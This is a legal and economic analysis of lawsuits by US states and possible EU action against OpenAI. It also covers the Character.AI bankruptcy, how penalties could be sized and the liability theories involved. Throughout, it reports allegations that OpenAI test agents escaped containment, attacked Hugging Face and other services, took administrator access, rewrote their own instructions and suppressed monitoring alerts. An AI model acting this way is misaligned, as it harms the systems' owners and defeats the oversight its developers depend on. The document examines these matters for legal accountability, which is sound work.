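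Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each brought this kind of claim against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that all eight also allege a public nuisance. The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Unusually for a case mostly about a chatbot, they also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

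The complaints overlap heavily. Iowa and Florida both allege that OpenAI's drive to win the AI race "aided and abetted" mass shooters and got minors addicted. Besides the chatbot, Kansas described agents that had hacked other companies and written themselves new instructions, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Nebraska also invoked its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said no system is perfect but the company had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them.

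Arizona's case shows why deception about a released product is fairly easy to prove. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, the state alleges that OpenAI concealed how "extraordinarily agreeable" it had made ChatGPT, and that the app's 13+ rating on Apple's App Store implied that sexual and violent content would be infrequent. Anyone can read the rating, and investigators can open an account and see what ChatGPT writes to a user who claims to be 13. The state could start the case without OpenAI's internal emails, though they would strengthen it.

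California's deception claim is harder because it concerns testing that no customer could see. According to CBS News, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI could answer that the way it contains unreleased prototypes doesn't influence anyone's decision to buy a ChatGPT subscription.

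*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps California here. The California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike under the unfair competition law over the company's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which the state may police for accuracy, even though they described how Nike's shoes were made rather than the shoes themselves. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether Nike had misled anyone.

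OpenAI could also argue that its assurances were puffery, meaning general praise that no reasonable person would take as fact. Florida's complaint quotes a statement that safety is core to the company's mission. The defence would work well for that statement but badly for a claim of constant oversight, because the logs can be checked to see whether anyone was watching.

Opacity matters most when the state has to prove what the company knew. By OpenAI's account, one team saw warning signs in May 2026, but the leaders handling security did not understand them. That split does not excuse the company if the test is whether it should have known, but it might if the claim is fraud, as one of Florida's is. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction after the trial judge let jurors combine what different employees knew. Courts are more reluctant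 to combine employees' knowledge when a claim requires an intent to deceive.

The states also use OpenAI's own warnings against it. California pointed out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, the state also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. Florida quoted Altman telling the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that they could control it (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

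Such warnings help a developer defend against a deception claim because they disclose the danger, but they hurt its defense in a negligence case by showing that it could foresee that danger. American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The rules usually do not protect a published investigation of what went wrong. A regulator that wants developers to keep publishing would do better to build its case on what a company concealed than on what it admitted.

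### Public nuisance

In California, public nuisance covers conduct that harms health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a community or a considerable number of people. A public nuisance claim does not require a misleading statement or a customer. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the state's Supreme Court said the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Courts decide whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

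California's suit over the Hugging Face incident rests on public nuisance and on the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. It seeks penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

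The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The office also said the full extent of the problem remained unknown because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

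California brought neither claim under SB 53, and none of the main press accounts of the complaint mentions that statute. There are several likely reasons. A state official had already said that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI could have cited that statement against the state. A framework claim would have required proof that OpenAI broke a specific promise about containing test agents. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the unfair competition law expressly lets a court order a company to change its conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, which suggests that the current text does not require much.

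The unfair competition law also lets the state treat violations of other laws as unlawful business practices. California could in principle add a breach of SB 53 later if its lawyers found one. Hacking laws are less promising because they usually apply only to someone who knowingly gains access, and OpenAI says no human directed the intrusion.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company could not control its drugs after selling them. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially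 classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

Control, which Johnson & Johnson lacked, is easier to show in California's case. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers for its own purposes, much as a factory runs a furnace that sends smoke over its neighbours. California's difficulty is that few people were affected. The intrusion reached one company's servers and a few accounts elsewhere, so OpenAI can argue that it was a private wrong against Hugging Face. The state answers that the next escape could reach a hospital or a power grid. To support this, it needs the records of the other 80 or so losses of control, and only OpenAI holds most of those records.

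OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the agents. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Product liability and negligence

Florida's lawsuit was the first by a state against OpenAI and remains the broadest. It contains ten counts: four under the state's consumer protection act, and one each for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. All but the fraud count also name Altman personally. Florida alleges that he released GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, without enough safety review. The state is asking for a jury trial, civil penalties, punitive damages, limits on collecting children's data and a ruling that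 ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

The design and warning claims rest on strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The state must prove that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective when OpenAI released it, and that the defect caused harm. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have designed it more safely. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can win on consumer expectations without proving that a safer design existed.

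Strict liability suits a case against an opaque company because the state does not have to show what employees knew. It must show a defect, which it can look for in the product itself. But the claim covers only products that have left the company's control. OpenAI's prototype never left its control with the company's consent, so product liability is a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident.

Causation is the weak point of Florida's case. According to WPTV, the state cites research that teenagers who spend more time on ChatGPT are lonelier. This correlation could mean that ChatGPT makes teenagers lonely or that lonely teenagers turn to ChatGPT. Evidence about an individual death is more direct, but OpenAI can argue that someone else's decision caused the death.

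OpenAI is already making this argument in private lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. It says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not a product and that its maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

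Negligence reaches further than product liability because it covers conduct as well as products. A plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short, and that this caused harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the standard of care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. If $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the chance of an accident without it and $L$ the loss from the accident, a company is careless to omit the precaution when

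$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that better containment would have cost a developer $5 million and an escape could cause $1 billion of damage. If the chance of an escape appeared to be 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $1 million, and skipping the precaution would be reasonable. If warning signs then raised the chance to 2 percent, the expected loss would be $20 million, and skipping it would be careless. A case against OpenAI would therefore depend heavily on what its staff saw in May and whom they told. The company holds the evidence for the cost of containment, the chance of an escape and the potential damage.

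An old rule can help a plaintiff without access to such evidence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not say how it had happened. The English court let the jury infer carelessness, because properly handled barrels do not normally fall out of windows. A state could make the same argument about an agent that escapes a sealed test environment. OpenAI would reply that every major laboratory has found agents misbehaving, so escapes may happen even to careful developers.

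That reply is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none. Hand wrote in the opinion that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A state could cite that decision against OpenAI, but it would need an expert to explain what proper containment was in mid-2026, and most such experts work for the developers.

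The state also has to show a harm it can sue over. Hugging Face could sue for the cost of its own clean-up, but an attorney general normally needs an injury to the state or to its people generally. This may be why California, whose case concerns break-ins at a few organisations, did not plead negligence. Florida argues that ChatGPT harmed users throughout the state. It can take some encouragement from a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their social media services, according to the Daily Journal.

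On 28 September, without waiting for a verdict, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida cited the Hugging Face incident, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and attempted hacks of US government websites. Florida argues that it needs to show only that it will probably win, without proving irreparable harm, because the consumer protection act authorises injunctions. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with further safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has reported a ruling on the motion.

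### Failing to assess risk under the AI Act

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has to show that a company provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk and failed in one of its duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. It does not have to identify a victim or a misleading statement. The Act also requires providers to keep documentation, so a missing assessment can itself prove a breach. This gives the Commission an advantage over American regulators, who have to explain gaps in the evidence themselves.

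Proving that an assessment is inadequate is harder than proving that it is missing. A developer can produce a long document in which it considers escape from a test environment and rates it unlikely. The Commission would then need experts to explain why a competent assessor would have rated escape as more likely, and the developer could point to its compliance with the code of practice.

The main legal dispute is whether these duties cover research. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Both exclusions appear to apply to a prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to sell.

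The Commission has several possible answers, but none is conclusive. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, not accidental escapes. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the next sentence repeats the exception for prototypes. A stronger answer is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the intrusion. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, the company's duties continued even while engineers were also using the model in a test.

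The Commission reportedly plans to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, a company that sells advanced models in Europe must consider what similar models might do inside its own laboratory. This makes sense as safety policy, because a prototype can reveal dangers in models that share its design, but its legal basis is less secure. Article 55 attaches duties to particular models, and a court may refuse to extend a duty about a released model to an unreleased one.

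The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, after the July intrusion. EU law forbids retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could challenge a fine based only on July's events. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessments remained inadequate after 2 August, which may be one reason it asked how the company had changed them since the summer.

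### Free speech, Section 230 and federal law

In American courts, a developer may also try to defeat a case before anyone examines its conduct. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in the Florida State University shooting litigation. A widow suing the company has replied that free speech cannot shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

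The best-known ruling on this defence is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with them for months, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing partly that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

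Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. States can likewise draft claims about design to avoid the speech defence. Florida is challenging ChatGPT's memory feature and the free version's lack of an age check, as well as the advice ChatGPT gives. But Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

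The First Amendment defence is weak in California's suit. Breaking into a server is conduct, even if a model does it by producing text. The amendment also does not protect misleading commercial statements, although the state still has to prove that OpenAI's safety assurances were commercial and misleading. The defence helps OpenAI most against orders about how ChatGPT talks, such as the ban on first-person language that Florida requested.

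Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network is usually not liable for its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the usual view is that Section 230 gives its developer little protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court did not decide the point. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. A developer would have a better argument under Section 230 if its chatbot merely repeated a web page, but it would have none if its agents broke into someone's computers.

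A developer can also argue that federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. This argument has little federal law to rely on for frontier safety, because Congress has passed no statute on it. Children's privacy does have a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and one of Florida's counts uses it as a measure of what counts as unfair.

OpenAI used that count to move the whole case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that applying COPPA to AI raised a new question of federal law. Florida replied that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and asked OpenAI to pay its legal costs (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 14 September 2026). The dispute over which court should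 hear the case cost Florida about ten weeks. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the count. Altman has reserved a separate defence that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

Florida may also face a constitutional objection that California does not, because Florida is asking its own court to stop a company in San Francisco from developing models. The Supreme Court gave states some room to pass laws that affect other states in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms elsewhere. But that law governed what sellers could bring into California, whereas Florida wants to control what OpenAI builds in another state.

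### Easy claims and far-reaching claims

A regulator can prove the narrow claims mostly from documents and products it already has, but an attorney general could win a case about an App Store rating without learning anything about escaped agents. Nuisance, negligence and Article 55 can cover the development of a dangerous model, but the regulator has to prove what the staff knew, or what a careful laboratory would have done.

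Pleading several claims together reduces the risk of losing the whole case. California's pairing does this well because the deception claim could survive even if a court decides that too few people were affected to establish a public nuisance. But a long list of counts, such as Florida's ten, gives a defendant more to attack and can delay the strong claims, as the COPPA count did. An attorney general with a weak count also has to consider other states, because an early defeat would give every developer a ruling to cite.

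| Claim | How hard to prove | Decisive evidence | Main defence | Reach over dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of safety framework (SB 53) | Easy if the promise is precise | Framework, safety report, internal test results | The wording does not require it | Only what the developer promised |
| Deception and unfair practices | Fairly easy for released products, harder for internal testing | Public statements, product tests, internal messages | Puffery, or the company disclosed the risk | Indirect, through statements about safety |
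| Product liability | Moderate to hard, mainly because of causation | The product's design and its effects on users | A chatbot is not a product; someone else caused the harm | None before release |
| Negligence | Hard | Warning signs, cost of precautions, expert evidence | The harm was unforeseeable; the company took reasonable care | Broad, if someone suffers harm |
| Public nuisance | Hard | Records of incidents and of what staff knew | Too few people affected; the law does not extend this far | Broad, including the threat of future harm |
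| Article 55 of the AI Act | Easy if an assessment is missing, hard if it is merely poor | Risk assessments, incident reports, access to the model | The research exemption | Potentially broad, but disputed for unreleased models |

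## Setting the size of the penalty

After a regulator proves a violation, American courts set the civil penalty within a statutory maximum, while the European Commission sets its own fines. A developer treats too small a penalty as a business expense, but too large a penalty may bankrupt it or make it abandon useful work.

### Harm divided by the chance of detection

A regulator can rarely work out what a developer gained by cutting a corner, since that depends on the developer's private plans and on its rivals'. The harm to other people is often easier to estimate. The economist Gary Becker laid the groundwork for a harm-based rule in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked it out for the courts in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If $H$ is the harm from a breach and $p$ is the chance that the company has to pay for it, the penalty should be

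$$S = \frac{H}{p}.$$

Suppose that skipping a containment check causes $30 million of harm on average, and one in ten developers that skip it ends up paying a penalty. The right penalty is $300 million, because the expected penalty then equals the harm. A developer that would save $20 million by skipping the check faces an expected penalty of $30 million, so it runs the check.

A developer that would gain $50 million skips the check and accepts the risk of the penalty. The rule is designed to allow this, because the gain is larger than the harm. It suits a delayed shipment better than an escaped AI agent, since the developer keeps the gain and other people bear the harm. A legislature that wants nobody to skip the check needs to base the penalty on the largest gain any developer could make, even if that is well above $H/p$.

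The chance $p$ depends on detecting the harm, tracing it to a developer, and winning the case. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion into its systems but did not know whose agents were responsible. Suppose victims notice 90 percent of such intrusions, investigators trace half of those to a developer, and the regulator wins 60 percent of the resulting cases. The developer then pays for 27 percent of intrusions, so the penalty should be about 3.7 times the harm.

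Becker also pointed out that fines cost little to collect, while investigators need salaries. So the cheapest way to deter violations is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. A statutory cap on fines rules this out. Hiring more investigators cannot make up for a $1 million cap, because even a developer that was always caught would pay only $1 million for causing $30 million of harm.

### The caps compared with revenue

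SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. OpenAI, with revenue of $10 billion a quarter, takes in that much in about 13 minutes, and Anthropic, with $17 billion a quarter, does so in about eight. At OpenAI's current rate, the penalty is the same share of a year's revenue as $1.50 is of a $60,000 salary. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

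European fines can be much larger. At OpenAI's present revenue of about $40 billion a year, 3 percent of turnover is $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The ceiling in an actual case would probably be lower at first, because the AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025 (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*), and 3 percent of that is $390 million. As long as a developer keeps growing fast, this lag holds its maximum fine well below 3 percent of its current revenue.

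Neither law caps the total penalty for a case in the way these comparisons suggest. SB 53's limit applies to each violation, so if each of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control had involved a separate breach, the maximum would have been about $80 million, still less than a day's revenue.

### What counts as one violation

California's lawsuit asks for up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The court could use any of several units found in the complaint and Hugging Face's log of the attack.

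| Unit | Number | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Services that the agents entered | 5 | $12,500 |
| Losses of control reported by OpenAI | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Actions in Hugging Face's log | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| People who read a misleading assurance (invented figure) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California wants these penalties from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK. It has named two OpenAI entities, which could double every total. The same report says the 80 losses of control are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many of the 17,000 log entries may be steps in a single break-in, or part of the decoy activity mentioned in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

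In deception cases, California courts have mostly counted violations by the number of people exposed to the deception. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted the customers who heard misrepresentations, not the misrepresentations made to each. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court applied similar reasoning to newspaper advertising. It allowed at least one violation per publication, plus more for people who read the advertisement or responded to it.

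Other judges have chosen units that produce a manageable total. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons, the trial court counted days rather than the much larger number of customers, and the penalty came to $6.8 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted about 275,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each. The appeals court cut the penalty from $344 million to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales staff said in some conversations.

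Under these rulings, California could collect far more on its deception claim than on its claim about the attack, because only a few organisations suffered intrusions, while a great many Californians could have read OpenAI's assurances about its testing. The state would still have to show how many people saw those assurances.

A court can keep the penalty small even when it counts many violations. The unfair competition law requires judges to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant is worth. In *People v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), the California Supreme Court also compared the penalty with the harm, the defendant's culpability and its ability to pay when deciding whether a fine was unconstitutionally excessive. A sensible court would first estimate the harm and the chance of detection to set a target penalty, then choose a legally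 defensible unit of violation that comes near it. If the Hugging Face intrusion did $10 million of damage and the multiplier is 3.7, the target is $37 million. The court could come close to that by counting logged actions but not by counting incidents.

Florida has more room than California to seek a large penalty. Its complaint seeks up to $10,000 per violation and alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). One violation for each of 20,000 children would put the maximum at $200 million. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and one violation for each of two million users would raise the maximum to $20 billion. A judge is unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives Florida bargaining power.

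### The value of a few months' lead

A penalty has to outweigh what a developer gains by cutting safety testing, such as launching before a competitor. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google released a rival model and cut months of safety testing to one week, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. No court has tested that claim.

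If a developer can win customers and investors by launching first, even the European ceiling may be too low. IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman, Accusing Company of Prioritizing Profits* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026. If a lead of a few months raised that valuation by 1 percent, shareholders would gain $8.5 billion, about seven times a fine of 3 percent of current annual revenue. They would also have that gain years before a fine was upheld on appeal.

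Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that this race distorts developers' choices more than any inability to pay for accidents. Unprofitable start-ups depend on investors' confidence, so falling behind a rival threatens their survival more immediately than a rare disaster does. He notes that leading firms have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or run them only after release. In a survey he cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

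Because developers are racing each other, a penalty is also more effective when every developer expects to face it. A developer that stops for a month of checks while its rivals carry on loses a month's lead. If its rivals have to stop too, it loses little, so a smaller penalty is enough to make it comply. A regulator that enforces against one developer at a time therefore needs larger penalties.

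California also seeks the surrender of profits, which has no fixed cap and is based directly on the gain. But the profit from one unreleased prototype is very hard to calculate, and OpenAI may have made none in the accounting sense. Trout cites a report that OpenAI's own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Taking back the gain also deters poorly when detection is rare, because a developer caught one time in ten keeps the gain from the other nine.

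### Companies that cannot pay

A penalty can also be too large for the company to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell found that how this affects safety depends on the liability rule as well as the company's assets.

Suppose a precaution costs $60 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to take it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the disaster whether or not it was careful, but if it has $40 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. The precaution therefore saves it only $40 million on average, so it does not spend the $60 million.

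Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing. If it skips the $60 million precaution, it takes a 0.2 percent chance of losing $40 billion, an expected loss of $80 million, so it now has reason to spend the $60 million. In this example, strict liability gives a developer enough reason to take the precaution only if it has at least $60 billion, while negligence does so for any developer with at least $30 billion. But negligence requires a court to know what proper care was, which is the fact an opaque developer can most easily hide.

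A company can also make itself unable to pay. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that American companies had moved hazardous work into small corporations with few assets to avoid liability. A developer could do the same by running its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with little money. Florida has named five OpenAI entities as defendants, which makes it harder to keep the money in one company and the liability in another.

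### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Ryan's (2026) *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* reported that its business declined after its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google under a licensing deal. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* put the company's assets and debts at between $50 million and $100 million each. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

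Pennsylvania had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that pretended to be doctors, and Texas had investigated its mental health claims. Ryan reported that the New York Attorney General's office recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Character.AI disputed how the office described its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters and restrictions on open-ended chat for minors.

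A state can still sue a bankrupt company to enforce its safety laws, but it generally cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy case. When a court liquidates a company, fines usually rank behind the claims of ordinary creditors. A large penalty would have had little effect on Character.AI's managers, and in some circumstances it could have reduced the money left for injured families.

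The attorneys general focused on the sale instead. On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 of them filed a notice listing the safety and privacy problems that any sale would have to address. They said they acted partly because of "the speed at which bankruptcy cases progress" (National Law Review, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

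The conditions mattered because users' conversations were among the company's main assets. Character.AI's privacy policy said that it might disclose information when selling the business, but a separate notice said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". One chatbot had apparently promised a user that anything shared would stay between them. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, objected that users had not been warned. The judge ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

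The ombudsman must report to the court on how a sale would improve or harm users' privacy, and on how to limit the harm. The bankrupt company's estate pays the fee. Courts have used such ombudsmen before, and companies have often resisted. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it argued that the law did not require an ombudsman and proposed a "customer data representative" instead (Bauer, 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*). The court appointed an ombudsman anyway.

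Two buyers sought different parts of Character.AI. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) reports that Disney offered up to $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and agreed to hire at least 60 employees, most of the staff. The attorneys general objected to this deal too. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong called the two proposed sales a guise for escaping legal liability, since buyers in bankruptcy can often take a company's assets without its old debts.

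The bidder for the app itself was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November. Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day, with an offer of $10 million in cash, and asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's backer confidential. On 20 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and the sale terms. The files covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million whose users had registered as under 18. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the states complained the contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data.

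The states' main legal argument rested on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to manage its property as state law demands, according to Athrappully's *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (2026). On that view, a company legally barred from selling a child's conversations in September was still barred in December. At a minimum, the states wanted the court to remove the most sensitive conversations from the sale. The judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, KALW reported in *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026).

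Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. CNA identified the bidder's backer as the venture fund Octave. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. It said adults' chat histories would transfer so that those users could keep using the service, and that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

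Excluding minors' accounts gives the states part of what they asked for, though the company may have had its own reasons for doing so. The sale still includes adults' conversations about suicide or illness, as well as those of any child who gave a false age and got past the company's checks. Alaska's acting attorney general also worried that a new owner could reverse the voluntary limits on minors' use of the chatbots, according to Alaska Native News (2026).

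Strict privacy terms cost creditors money. When the bookseller Borders collapsed, its ombudsman recommended asking customers for consent before transferring their data. The buyer, Barnes & Noble, replied that this would destroy the deal's value. Character.AI's two sales together bring in less than $45 million in cash. A regulator that expects a developer to fail should therefore secure limits on the use of its data while the company can still afford to accept them.

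### Could a large developer run out of money?

Character.AI was much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Trout examined whether larger companies could pay for a catastrophe by supposing that each suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which had little cash to spare but might raise more if its investors stayed calm.

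Those judgements date from 2025, when Anthropic was taking in about $2 billion a year. It now takes in far more than that each month. A $20 billion debt would be little more than 2 percent of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. Both companies now look much safer on Trout's test.

A highly valued developer may not have the cash to pay a very large debt, and a disaster large enough to create one would also frighten the investors who would have to cover it. The Californian utility PG&E had millions of captive customers and valuable physical assets, but it went bankrupt in 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion. An AI catastrophe could cost more than either, and even the technology giants might be unable to pay $500 billion in full.

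Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of this risk before any harm occurs. If an insurer thought a developer had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, the annual premium would be $20 million, ignoring overheads. Better containment that halved the chance would save the developer $10 million a year. An insurer can also refuse cover until the developer opens its records, whereas a regulator may have to go to court for them.

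Developers are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily. A company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no reason to insure losses it would never pay, and existing policies exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout wants to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. The joint insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

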